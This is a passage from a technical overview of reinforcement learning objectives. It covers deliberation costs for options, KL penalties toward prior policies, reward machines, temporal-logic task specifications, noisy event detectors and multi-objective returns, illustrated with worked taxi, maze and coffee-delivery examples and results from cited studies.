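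However, the learned options tend to get shorter. If the higher-level policy always picks the best option, V(s) equals the highest available Q(s, o), so A can never be above 0. The updates then make an option more likely to stop whenever it looks even slightly worse than another, and never make it less likely to stop. If the higher-level policy sometimes chooses at random, A becomes positive for the best option, but only slightly. Bacon and colleagues say the shortening is to be expected, since primitive actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process. J counts only rewards, so changing where one option ends and the next begins doesn't affect it unless the rewards change too.

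The opposite failure is also possible. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that the higher-level policy may pick one option and keep it for the whole task. An option with a flexible enough policy can behave optimally by itself, so J does not penalize this either.

### A charge for choosing again

Bacon and colleagues countered the shrinkage by adding 0.01 to A, which favours continuing. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, supplied a rationale for such a margin. They start from bounded rationality, the idea that a sensible agent allows for limits on its own computation. They assume that choosing an option takes effort, while following one costs little. The agent should therefore maximise return while keeping its deliberation below some limit. They replace the limit with a price, the *deliberation cost* η, and maximise

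J(π) − η D(π)

where D is the expected discounted number of times an option ends and the agent has to choose again.

Longer options spread the penalty over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ after each step, its expected discounted length is 1 / (1 − γκ), so the penalty per step is (1 − γκ)η. With γ = 0.99, the penalty per step is η for an option that always stops after one step and about 0.11η for one that continues with probability 0.9.

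The effect on the stopping rule follows in one line. Suppose the agent arrives in a state where the option stops with probability β. Leaving out the discount for that step, the state is worth

(1 − β) Q + β (V − η) = Q − β (A + η)

Raising β therefore helps only if A + η is negative, so the value of choosing again must exceed the value of continuing by more than η. If continuing is worth 0.50 and choosing again is worth 0.52, an agent without the penalty learns to stop, but an agent with η = 0.03 learns to continue.

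Harb and colleagues tried two versions on Atari games. In the full version, the values in A include future penalties. In the short-sighted version, they come from the game's reward alone, and only the immediate penalty affects stopping. The 0.01 margin in option-critic is an example of the short-sighted version.

| Charge | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
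| Short-sighted, η = 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| Short-sighted, η = 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| Short-sighted, η = 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |
| Full, η = 0.01 | 421 | 700 | 182 | 13,835 |
| Full, η = 0.02 | 285 | 6,800 | 383 | 13,970 |
| Full, η = 0.03 | 567 | 2,450 | 392 | 19,745 |

Without a switching penalty, the probability of ending an option rose quickly to 100%, so every option lasted a single step. The penalty made options last longer. In Amidar, where the player has to cover a grid of corridors while avoiding enemies, the agent kept one option along a corridor and ended it mainly at intersections.

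The scores are harder to interpret. A short-sighted penalty of 0.02 beat no penalty on all four games, but the full version with η = 0.01 did worse than no penalty on three of them. The scores also vary irregularly as η changes, and there is only one score for each setting, so some of the differences may be chance. The effect of a given η also differs between games because it depends on the size of the game's rewards.

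### When the charge changes the best policy

In the maze, the direct route takes six primitive actions and the route through ψ takes two ready-made options. Suppose the agent receives a penalty of η whenever an option ends before the goal, and a primitive action counts as a one-step option. The agent is then penalised five times on the direct route and once on the route through ψ.

| η | Direct route | Route through ψ |
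|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

When the penalty is above about 0.067, a perfect learner takes the 10-step route. The landmark ψ was only a hint, but the penalty gives it a lasting influence on behaviour. ψ is still not a requirement, because the agent could return to a route that avoids it if given a new option that bypasses ψ.

The result therefore depends on which options the agent can have. If it can learn an option that follows the whole direct route, it never has to choose again and keeps the full 0.59. With sufficiently flexible options, then, the penalty does not reduce task reward. But one option that covers the whole task becomes an ideal solution, so a penalty meant to prevent options that are too short encourages options that never end.

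Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, argue that an agent should persist with an option only where it is better than the alternatives. They replace the fixed η with a charge that depends on the state and the current option:

C(s, o) = max(0, Q(s, o) − the highest Q(s, o′) among the other options)

Ammoura and colleagues train the agent to predict this gap separately from maximising its return. A penalty can only lower the return, so if the agent learned the penalty by maximising its return after penalties, it would learn a penalty of 0.

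They compared several charges in the four rooms, over ten training runs each. All the agents reached the goal every time.

| Charge | Steps to the goal | Average steps per option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 1.5 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 30.2 | 2.3 |
| Lower for options that last longer | 68.7 | 27.3 |
| Opportunity cost | 19.1 | 3.0 |

The duration-based penalty produced by far the longest options but also the longest journeys, so long options don't by themselves improve performance. In a second task, the agent steered a ball around obstacles to a goal that moved after 250 episodes. Over the next ten episodes, the agent with the opportunity cost succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 18% for a fixed penalty and 15% for the duration-based penalty. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 27 to 38 percentage points.

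With exact values, the opportunity cost also does better on the test of perfect learning. The agent would incur a penalty only for abandoning an option that is strictly the best, which a perfect learner has no reason to do, so it could follow the best policy its options allow without penalty. Ammoura and colleagues leave open whether learning converges to exact values, since the penalty and the value estimates keep changing each other.

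### The price of leaving a prior policy

The other term compares the agent's policy with a *prior policy*, π₀, which gives the probability of each action before the agent considers the specific task. The prior can encode knowledge about long stretches of behaviour, such as how to walk or which places usually come next.

The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

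KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σₐ π(a | s) log [ π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ]

It is 0 when the two policies agree in state s and grows as π favours actions that π₀ makes unlikely. Tirumala, Noh and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL*, train agents to maximise

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( rₜ − α KL(π ‖ π₀) ) ]

where α is the price of departing from the prior. The charge depends on the policy's probabilities as well as on what happens, so it isn't an ordinary Markov reward, a difference that matters for expressivity.

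For a single decision, the solution takes only a few steps, which *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets out for a language model choosing a response. The agent wants the probabilities π(a) that maximise

Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − α Σₐ π(a) log [ π(a) / π₀(a) ]

subject to adding up to 1. Adding a multiplier λ for that condition and setting the derivative for each action to 0 gives

Q(a) − α ( log [ π(a) / π₀(a) ] + 1 ) + λ = 0

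Apart from Q(a), π(a) and π₀(a), everything here is the same for all actions. Solving for π(a) therefore gives

π(a) = π₀(a) exp(Q(a) / α) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all actions. The agent starts from the prior and shifts probability towards actions with higher values. The same formula holds in each state of a longer task if Q counts future rewards minus future charges. For any α above 0 this solution is unique, as *Advantage Matching* (2026) notes.

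Suppose two actions have prior probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and values 0 and 1. With α = 1, the numerators are 0.9 and 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27, so the agent takes the better action with probability 0.23. With α = 0.2, the second numerator is 0.1 × e⁵ ≈ 14.8, and the probability rises to 0.94. The two actions are equally likely when α is about 0.46.

Even a perfect learner would make these choices. With α = 1, it takes the first action 77% of the time, although the second is better for the task. After the penalty, always taking the second action would score 1 − log 10 ≈ −1.30, while following the prior would score 0.1. Without the penalty, always taking the second action would score higher than following the prior.

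Suppose that in the maze only the first move commits the agent to a route, and the prior gives the route through ψ a probability of 0.9. With α = 0.1, a perfect learner still takes that route 54% of the time, and with α = 0.01 it almost never does. The numbers are the same for a taxi rewarded only for arriving, so the prior can make the pick-up likely without making it required.

Lowering α towards 0 removes most of the prior's influence. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows that the prior still breaks ties, because the agent divides its choices among equally rewarded outcomes in the prior's proportions. Actions with a prior probability of exactly 0 also stay excluded, since any use of them would make the KL divergence infinite.

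### Priors that capture habits and sequences

A designer can train π₀ instead of writing it by hand. In *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020) train the prior to imitate the agent across many related tasks while withholding some information from it, such as the location of the goal. If the prior had all the information, it could copy the policy exactly and the penalty would disappear. The restricted prior instead learns what the tasks have in common.

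In one experiment, a simulated humanoid had to walk to a series of targets. A prior that received only information about the body learned to walk forward with occasional sharp turns. The KL divergence was low while the humanoid walked towards a target and spiked whenever a new target made it change direction. The penalty therefore fell mainly on changes of activity, much like a deliberation cost, although nobody had divided the behaviour into options.

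The prior can also have two levels. A higher level picks an abstract action z, and a lower level turns z into movements. Both the agent and the prior have this form, and the total divergence is at most the sum of two parts:

KL(actions) ≤ KL(choice of z) + E[ KL(movements, given z) ]

The designer can then hide different information from each level. The agent can also reuse the prior's lower level unchanged, which makes the second part 0 and leaves a penalty only for unusual choices of z.

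On tasks where a simulated robot pushed boxes to targets, two-level priors generally helped more than single-level ones, especially on the harder tasks. Tirumala and colleagues measured an average divergence of 2.64 between the agent and a two-level prior, compared with 11.35 for a single-level prior. The single-level prior described each movement with one bell curve. When the goal could be on the left or the right, that curve has to cover both directions and may centre on an action that suits neither.

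Levels mattered less for knowledge about the order of stages. Tirumala and colleagues trained priors on a task in which a point had to visit targets, and the previous two targets affected which one was likely to come next. They then transferred the priors to a task with a fixed sequence of four targets that was likely under the original rules. The table shows the average return from following each prior on the new task, before any further learning.

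| Prior | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| One level | 33.9 | 82.0 |
| Two levels | 43.8 | 81.3 |

Priors with memory could reproduce the order of the targets, and adding a second level to them gave no further benefit. Agents also learned the new task faster with these priors. With a four-legged robot in place of the point, memory still helped, but the researchers found no advantage in having two levels. This resembles Nachum and colleagues' finding that persistent exploration mattered more than hierarchy.

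### The cost of a wrong prior

A poor prior can slow learning. On a task where the agent had to push two boxes together, single-level priors slowed learning on average. Tirumala and colleagues traced this to a few priors that had been learned poorly in the first stage of training, and excluding them improved the results.

A penalty for leaving a prior behaviour can also limit what the agent does even after it has learned. In another task, a four-legged robot had to run down a corridor and jump a gap whose length varied. Its prior came from a walking task, which had taught it to move but not to jump far. An agent that could depart from the prior's lower level, with a penalty, learned to jump gaps of every length. An agent that had to reuse that level unchanged never matched it. Forced reuse is equivalent to an infinite penalty on new movements, so this is an extreme case. With a finite α the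 loss in performance is smaller, but it doesn't vanish with experience, whereas a wrong potential in potential-based shaping only delays learning.

A designer who treats the prior or the switching penalty as a hint can gradually reduce α or η to zero during training. The agent gets guidance early on and maximises J alone by the end. The prior must give every useful action some probability, or the agent may never try some of those actions.

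Sometimes the designer wants the prior's influence to last. When developers train a language model on human preferences, they usually first train a second model to predict which responses people prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that a language model that maximises this reward alone may exploit the prediction errors, so developers also penalise it for moving away from a reference model. This prior corrects a reward that the designer doesn't fully trust. Removing it at the end of training would defeat the purpose, because a perfect learner would be the best at finding those errors.

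### Do the charges represent real costs?

In reply to the objection that a penalty can make the agent choose a worse policy, Harb and colleagues argue that optimality in the usual sense ignores computation, so it can't explain why options are useful. An agent may have to run a large network or simulate several futures whenever it chooses an option. If this takes time or energy that the designer cares about, a policy with slightly less task reward and far fewer decisions may be better. Tirumala and colleagues similarly interpret the KL term as a penalty on using information about the goal to choose an action.

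The reply is sound when the penalty reflects a burden that remains after training. Planning drains a robot's battery however well the robot has learned, so the penalty belongs in the global objective. The reply is weaker when the burden exists only because learning is hard. A perfect learner has no such difficulty, so a permanent penalty would lower its task reward without any benefit.

The experiments mostly fit the second description. Harb and colleagues chose the range of η to suit the scale of the games' values, and they judged the agents by game score and did not measure computation. In their Atari agent, one network computes the option policies, stopping probabilities and option values from the same features, so choosing again probably takes little more computation than continuing with the current option. Tirumala and colleagues also tuned α separately for each task. In these studies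 the penalties are training aids, and the designers still judge the result by the task's own reward.

If deliberation takes real time, the designer can include that time in the environment. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) proposes a model in which thinking takes time steps, and suggests it as an alternative to a deliberation cost. Discounting or a negative reward per step then discourages slow decisions, and the designer doesn't have to guess η.

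If making decisions uses real resources but the task matters more, the designer can rank task reward above saving decisions instead of weighting the two. In *Let it Cook*, Watson, Krishna and colleagues (2026) train agents that prefer the policy with more task reward and, between policies with equal task reward, the one that makes fewer decisions. An agent can save decisions by committing to wait for a fixed number of steps, during which it neither senses nor computes. Rescaling the penalty per decision doesn't change this ranking. The method did about as well as a weighted sum with the best of eight weights, without a search for the right weight in each task. It treats estimated task rewards as equal when they differ by less than a small tolerance, because learned estimates rarely tie exactly.

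In one task, the agent had to cook soup, which took 18 steps, and then serve it. The agent could wait for 5 or 15 steps at a time. A single wait of 15 steps would have saved the most decisions during cooking, but the whole task would then have taken at least 37 steps. The agent instead fetched a dish while the soup cooked, waited twice for 5 steps, and finished in 33.

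## Reward machines and temporal logic

Bonuses, potentials and penalties all let the taxi skip its passenger in at least some cases. To require the pick-up, the designer has to put it into the task's reward, R. That is easy if the state records who is aboard. If the state contains only the taxi's location, the step into the destination looks the same with and without a passenger, so no Markov reward can require the pick-up, and the reward has to depend on what happened earlier.

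A *reward machine* is a finite-state machine that tracks the stage of a task and determines which reward applies at each stage. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Machines* that somebody has to program the reward function anyway, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent. An agent that can see the stages may learn faster than one that receives only the rewards.

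### Delivering coffee

A reward machine has four components:

- a finite set U of machine states, including a starting state u₀ and possibly some final states;
- a set of events that the agent can detect, such as reaching the office;
- a transition rule, which gives the next machine state from the current one and the events that have just occurred;
- a reward rule, which gives each machine state its own reward function R(s, a, s′).

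A separate *labelling function*, or event detector, maps each step in the environment to the events that occurred. In a *simple* reward machine, each transition gives a fixed number as its reward.

Toro Icarte and colleagues use the example of an office grid where the agent has to deliver coffee without stepping on any of the decorations. The machine needs two states besides the end:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
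|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, no coffee yet | Coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀, no coffee yet | Decoration | End | 0 |
| u₁, has coffee | Office | End | 1 |
| u₁, has coffee | Decoration | End | 0 |

After any other event, the machine stays where it is and the reward is 0. Suppose the agent wanders around before it finds the coffee:

1. It walks through the office. The machine is in u₀, where the office has no effect, so the reward is 0.
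2. It reaches the coffee. The machine moves to u₁, again with a reward of 0.
3. It walks back into the office. The machine ends the task with a reward of 1.

The agent has taken the same step into the office twice and received a reward of 0 the first time and 1 the second. If it had stepped on a decoration in between, the task would have ended with no further reward.

This machine discourages broken decorations but doesn't forbid them. Suppose a 6-step delivery route has a 10% chance of breaking a decoration and a 10-step route has none. With γ = 0.9, the risky route is worth 0.9 × 0.59 ≈ 0.53 and the safe one 0.39, so a perfect learner takes the risky route, since breaking a decoration only loses it the reward for the coffee. A designer who minds broken decorations more than missing coffee has to put a negative reward on the transitions where a decoration breaks.

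### The taxi as a machine

The taxi's machine has the same form, with the pick-up in place of the coffee:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, empty | Pick-up | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀, empty | Destination | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁, passenger aboard | Destination | End | 1 |

The direct route is now worth 0, and the route through the pick-up point is worth 0.39. If the passenger were 7 steps from the start and 6 from the destination, the route through the pick-up point would still be worth 0.28. A one-time bonus of 0.5 failed to make that route better than the direct one at this distance. By the test of perfect learning, the pick-up is now part of the global objective.

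Adding a stage to the machine makes it a requirement only if the reward for finishing is unavailable until the stage is complete. A designer of the maze could add a machine state for having visited the landmark, but give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal from either state. The extra state would not change the best policy. If the designer also gave a reward of 0.5 for the transition into that state, the machine would reproduce the one-time bonus and its unwanted detour.

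### Joining the machine to the environment

The reward in these tasks depends on history, so it isn't Markov in the environment's state s. Toro Icarte and colleagues make it Markov by combining s with the machine's state u. In the combined process, each state is a pair (s, u), and the transition probabilities are

p(s′, u′ | s, u, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ is the machine state that follows u after this step, and 0 otherwise.

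The machine assigns the reward for the step in u. This *product construction* gives an ordinary Markov decision process in which every policy has the same expected return as in the original task with the machine attached. The agent can therefore use any standard learning method, provided its policy takes both s and u into account. For example, a taxi at a given crossroads may need to turn left if it is empty and right if it is full.

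A designer who adds "passenger aboard" to the taxi's state is doing the same thing by hand. A single reward function defined on the enlarged state can represent the stages of the task. But this state also makes the learning problem larger, since a machine with two states doubles the number of situations the agent has to learn about.

A reward machine has a finite number of states, so it can distinguish between histories only if regular expressions, which are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition, can describe the difference. This covers tasks with stages in a fixed order, stages in any order, loops, and things to avoid, but not unbounded counting. Suppose a taxi should be rewarded for returning to the depot only after it has dropped off exactly as many passengers as it picked up, however many that is. At least two of the 11 counts from 0 to 10 will leave a machine with 10 states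 in the same state, and it will treat them alike from then on. A machine can count up to a fixed number if it has a state for each count. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes beyond this limit by giving the machine a stack as extra memory.

### Learning from what would have happened

Toro Icarte and colleagues propose three ways for an agent to use the machine. The first is *counterfactual experience*. Ordinary Q-learning on the combined process uses each step to update estimates for the current machine state only. Because the agent has the machine, it can also compute the reward the same step would have earned in every other machine state. After moving from s to s′, it therefore updates its estimates once for each u in U.

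Suppose the agent reaches the office without coffee. With ordinary Q-learning, it learns only that this step earns nothing. With counterfactual experience, it also learns that the same step would have earned a reward of 1 in state u₁. By the time it finds the coffee, it may already know the way to the office.

With a table of values, this method converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The proof for ordinary Q-learning still applies because the invented experiences have the correct probabilities. The machine state does not affect where an action takes the agent, so a step observed in u₀ is equally good evidence about u₁.

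### Options from the machine's transitions

The second method derives options from the machine, so the designer doesn't have to specify them separately. Each transition from a machine state u to another state u′ becomes an option, which can start whenever the machine is in u and stops when the machine leaves u. The option's policy learns from the machine's reward plus a bonus for reaching u′. A higher-level policy chooses among the options and learns from the machine's reward alone. For instance, if the task is to deliver both coffee and mail, the higher-level policy can learn to fetch whichever is closer first.

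These options have the same flaw as the agent that left the room by the nearer door. Suppose one coffee machine is 3 steps from the agent and 9 from the office, and another is 4 steps from the agent and 5 from the office. With a bonus of 1 for getting coffee and γ = 0.9, the values are:

| | Nearer machine | Farther machine |
|---|---|---|
| Value within the option "get coffee" | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 |
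| Value for the whole delivery | 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31 | 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 |

The option goes to the nearer coffee machine. The higher-level policy can't correct this, because both coffee machines trigger the same transition and the policy can only choose "get coffee". The agent with counterfactual experience chooses the farther machine because it learns values for the combined process, where the value of standing at a coffee machine with coffee in hand includes the walk that follows.

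### Automatic shaping

The third method computes a potential for reward shaping from the machine. It treats the machine as a small decision process in which the agent can choose any transition, and finds the value of each machine state by value iteration. For the coffee task with γ = 0.9, u₁ has value 1 and u₀ has value 0.9. Toro Icarte and colleagues use the negatives of these values as potentials, and set the potential to 0 at the end of the task.

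The agent then receives 0.09 for every step it spends without coffee and 0.1 for every step with it. It also receives 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration, because that ends the task. These additions total 0.9 over any complete trajectory, so they don't change the ranking of policies, but the immediate reward for breaking a decoration could mislead an agent early in training. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that they can't fix this by giving good and bad endings different potentials, because the ranking is only guaranteed to stay the same if all endings have the same potential.

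### How the three methods compare

In the office grid, the agents learned four tasks at once, and Toro Icarte and colleagues compared their median performance over 60 runs. The agent using counterfactual experience quickly learned optimal behaviour on all four tasks. The agent with options learned faster at first but settled on a worse policy. Both did better than ordinary Q-learning on the combined process. In a larger grid modelled on Minecraft, with ten tasks such as making a bridge from iron and wood, the methods ranked in the same order, but ordinary Q-learning was much further behind.

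Two tasks with a simulated running robot show a clearer difference between the methods. In the first, the robot had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points as often as possible. It averaged 9 laps with counterfactual experience and about 6 with options. The option for reaching a point gave the robot no incentive to slow down before arriving, so it overshot and lost time turning round. Without either method, the robot did no better than a random policy after 30 million steps.

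The second task was to reach a distant point, F, as soon as possible. The machine also tracked four points on the way but gave no reward for reaching them. The agent with options did best, reaching F in under 90 steps. The agent with counterfactual experience reached it in 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable. Counterfactual experience helps when a step that is useless in one stage would have earned a reward in another, which was true of almost no early step in this task. The bonus for each option gave the robot something to learn from at every point. The robot has to pass the four points anyway, so leaving them out of the machine wouldn't change the best policy. This makes them hints, although they are written in the same notation as the requirements in the coffee task.

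Shaping was the least dependable of the three. In the grids, it helped ordinary Q-learning and counterfactual experience but made the agent with options worse. In a task with moving balls, where positions and speeds are continuous, it made every agent worse.

The faster learning takes more computation, because each step in the environment leads to many updates. Learning the ten Minecraft tasks together took 1.3 minutes with ordinary Q-learning, 49 with counterfactual experience and 62 with options.

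### Tasks as logical formulas

Instead of drawing a machine, a designer can state the task in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a formal language that engineers first used to specify how computer systems should behave. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, including F for "eventually" and G for "always". The taxi's task is

F (pick-up ∧ F destination)

which requires a pick-up at some time and arrival at the destination at that time or later. The rule about decorations is

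G ¬decoration

which means that the agent never breaks one. Software can translate many such formulas into reward machines, which lets designers write in the language they prefer while agents learn from a common format.

Used directly as an objective, a formula ranks policies by the probability of satisfying it:

J(π) = P(the trajectory satisfies the formula)

There is no discounting, which changes which delivery route is best. If the formula requires both delivery and unbroken decorations, the risky route scores 0.9 and the safe one scores 1, so the perfect learner now takes the safe one. But the taxi formula doesn't reward speed, so delivering the passenger in 10 steps and in 10,000 steps both score 1.

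### Formulas that an agent can't be sure of learning

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that most formulas of this kind pose a serious difficulty. They use a standard criterion for successful learning, which requires a single method to work in every environment. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ that the designer chooses, the agent must find a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps it needs may grow at most polynomially with the size of the environment, 1/ε and 1/δ.

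The problem arises, for example, when an agent has to reach a state h eventually and can choose between two actions. With a small probability p, one action leads to h and the other to a dead end. Otherwise, both leave the agent where it is. The agent doesn't know which action is which. Always choosing the action that can lead to h satisfies F h with probability 1, while always choosing the other satisfies it with probability 0.

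Until the agent has seen one of the two rare transitions, it can only guess. The chance of seeing one in N steps is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, so for any N there is a p small enough to make that chance negligible. Yang and colleagues derive the lower bound

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.1, the agent needs at least about 160 steps if p is 0.01 and about 16,000 if p is 0.0001. As p approaches 0, the bound grows without limit, although the environment still has the same few states.

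Discounted reward avoids the problem because it makes the choice matter less. If the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching h, with γ = 0.9 and p = 0.0001, the right action would be worth only about 0.001, since success would usually come too late to count for much. A wrong guess would lose no more than that, which is within any ordinary tolerance. Under F h, success gets full credit however late it comes, and a wrong guess loses all of that credit.

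According to the theorem, an agent can learn a formula by this criterion if and only if the formula is *finitary*, meaning some fixed number of steps always settles whether a trajectory satisfies it. "Deliver the passenger within 100 steps" is finitary, but "deliver the passenger eventually" isn't. Neither is "never break a decoration", because a violation could always come later. Yang and colleagues also ran several existing LTL learning methods on examples like this one, and the number of steps needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

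Agents may still learn such tasks in practice. The theorem concerns guarantees that hold in every environment, and rare transitions may not matter in the designer's own. A designer who knows a lower bound on the transition probabilities can obtain a guarantee. Otherwise, the choices are to add a deadline, accept whatever accuracy the agent can certify in the time available, or weaken the operators' meaning, for instance through discounting.

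### Reusing the stages

A policy learned for one reward machine is hard to reuse for another because it depends on what comes next in the first machine. In *The Logical Options Framework*, Araki, Li and colleagues (2021) train options that don't depend on what comes next. They translate the part of an LTL formula that specifies what must happen into a finite-state machine, and train one option for each subgoal, such as "go to the shop", that is the same at every stage of the task. They then plan a higher-level policy that selects an option in each machine state. When the task changes, only the higher-level policy has to be recomputed, which took 10 to 50 planning steps and no new experience in the environment.

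Araki and colleagues prove that the result is optimal under certain conditions, including that each subgoal corresponds to a single state. An option then can't end in a state that is easier to reach but makes the next stage harder. In their tests with simulated robot arms, this condition failed because subgoals were small regions of space. Agents trained on reward machines took about ten times as long to learn but ended up with higher returns. Araki and colleagues suggest that these agents could learn to swing the arm through one subgoal in a way that suited the next.

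The framework treats the other part of the formula, which specifies what must never happen, differently. In the experiments, breaking a rule such as "avoid obstacles" adds a penalty, and the options are trained to keep the total penalty low. As with the decorations, the agent could therefore do better by breaking the rule if obeying it required a long enough detour.

A reward machine for a task with many parts can become unmanageably large. In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2023) let one machine call another, as a program calls a subroutine. To make a book in their Minecraft-like grid, the agent needs paper and leather, and each has its own small machine that other tasks can also use. They prove that every hierarchy has an equivalent flat machine, so hierarchy doesn't let the designer specify any new tasks. But the flat machine's size can grow exponentially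 with the number of levels in the hierarchy.

The machine's size matters most when the agent has to learn the machine from experience. In a task where the agent fills a bucket with milk, learning a machine that could call an existing one took 1.5 seconds, while learning a flat machine took between 3.2 and 348 seconds, depending on the method. The agent's policies are recursively optimal at best because it trains the option for each call separately, so it may still go to the nearer coffee machine when that makes the whole task longer.

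### Machines written by language models

Writing a reward machine and its event detectors takes expertise. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model GPT-4o to write both from a description of the task and an image of the environment. A second model criticises each draft, though a person can do this instead. The machine for the DoorKey task gives a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, −0.2 for losing it, 0.3 for opening the door and 1 for reaching the goal.

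Agents trained with these machines solved three harder grid tasks with several dependent stages, on which the other agents made no progress. In a Minecraft-like world where the only reward was for mining a diamond, an agent trained with a machine learned to collect wood, stone, iron and the diamond in order, while ordinary PPO made almost no progress. Each result is an average over three runs.

Some of the machines needed human correction:

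- In a task with a locked door, the first version had no transition for dropping the key after picking it up.
- In a task with a key hidden in a side room, it gave too few intermediate rewards for the agent to learn from. A person suggested rewarding it for entering new rooms.
- In robot manipulation tasks, the rewards led the robot to grasp the object and then not move it. A person rescaled them.

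One of the published machines has an uncorrected problem. Its task requires the agent to get through two locked doors and pick up a ball, but the machine ends with a reward of 0.3 when the agent enters the last room, so the agent should never receive the machine's reward of 1 for picking up the ball there. The agent learned the task anyway because Creus Castanyer and colleagues add the machine's reward to the environment's own, which depends on finishing the task.

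The machines in this method are thus training signals, and the environment's reward remains the objective. Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that the best policy stays the same if no loop in the machine has a positive total reward and the final reward exceeds everything the agent can collect before it. These conditions stop an agent from collecting bonuses instead of finishing, but they don't preserve the best policy when rewards are discounted. For example, a one-time bonus of 0.5 for reaching the landmark in the maze satisfies both conditions but still makes the 10-step route beat the direct one.

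*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) uses the machine as the task's actual reward. The language model Gemma 4 wrote ten machines for each of twelve tasks in a grid, a robot scene and a 3D room. Of the 120 machines, 114 were equivalent to one written by an expert and six were malformed. When the model was given the expert's list of events, all 120 were correct. For tasks of this size, translating a description into stages is nearly solved, but detecting the events is harder.

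### When the event detector is wrong

Toro Icarte and colleagues assume that the event detector is always correct, which they acknowledge is unrealistic for many real tasks. The machine rewards the events that the detector reports, so a faulty detector can reward the wrong behaviour as well as slow learning. Suppose the taxi's detector reports a pick-up by mistake on 10% of steps. The taxi could drive to the square next to the destination, wait there for a false report if none has come yet, and then drive in. This plan has a value of about 0.41, compared with 0.39 for always collecting the passenger. The reward therefore favours leaving the passenger behind, even though the designer included the pick-up in the objective.

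Creus Castanyer and colleagues use short Python functions as detectors, which read the simulator's internal record to check, for instance, whether the agent is carrying a key. These detectors are accurate if the code is correct, but a robot with only a camera has no such record. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) instead learns a detector from recorded behaviour in which people have labelled the events. Parac and Ardon replace the human labels with labels from a vision-language model, which infers from each image which events have occurred.

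Asking the model about single events worked much better than asking it to judge the whole task. The agent succeeded at placing a cube in a drawer 87% of the time with the machine and 2% of the time when the same model judged whether the task was complete. Parac and Ardon used the expert's machines in these experiments, so the results measure the detector and not the language model's ability to write machines.

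To cope with wrong labels, the agent keeps a probability for each machine state and updates these probabilities after every image, using how often the detector misses each event or reports it falsely. The update also accounts for what is physically possible. If a drawer has to be unlocked before it can open, a report of an open drawer has little effect on the probabilities while the drawer is probably still locked. The agent's reward is the change in the total reward it has probably earned so far. The table gives success rates in the robot scene, averaged over five training runs.

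| Task | Trusting every label | Keeping probabilities | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and the window | 59% | 98% | 98% |
| Close both and lock them | 16% | 53% | 97% |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 53% | 73% | 72% |

Keeping probabilities made up for nearly all the errors in three of the four tasks. The exception was the only task that required the vision model to recognise a closed drawer and window, which it did least reliably. Even rare errors can matter over a long episode. When Parac and Ardon flipped 2% of the labels in the grid, success on a task that required visiting six objects in a partly fixed order fell to 55% for an agent that trusted every label and to 79% for one that kept probabilities.

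This remedy works best when errors are random. Parac and Ardon estimate the error rates from a small set of recorded trajectories with correct labels. If the detector mistakes a parked pram for a passenger, and the recordings rarely show the pram, the estimated rate of false reports will be low. A taxi trained by trial and error may then learn that driving past the pram is the quickest way to get the reward.

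## Several objectives at once

A reward machine combines the pick-up and the arrival into a single number. The designer can instead score each separately and decide afterwards how to combine the scores. This is *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, in which the reward for each step is a vector with one number per objective. The subgoal ψ and the main goal each have their own entry, and the rule for combining the entries determines whether ψ acts as a requirement or a hint.

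### Comparing policies on two scores

With several objectives, a policy has an expected return for each one, J₁, J₂ and so on. In both the taxi task and the maze, let J₁ be the expected discounted reward for reaching s₁, whether or not the agent has passed through ψ. Let J₂ be the probability that the agent visits ψ, which equals the expected return from an undiscounted reward of 1 for the first visit.

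| Policy | J₁, reaching s₁ | J₂, visiting ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 0.59 | 0 |
| Through ψ to s₁ | 0.39 | 1 |
| To ψ, then stay there | 0 | 1 |

*Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) says that one policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Going through ψ to s₁ dominates staying at ψ. Neither the direct route nor the route through ψ dominates the other, because each is better on one score. Dominance is therefore a *partial order*, which leaves some pairs of policies unranked, whereas a global objective has to rank them all. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy dominates it, and the return vectors of all such policies form the *Pareto front*.

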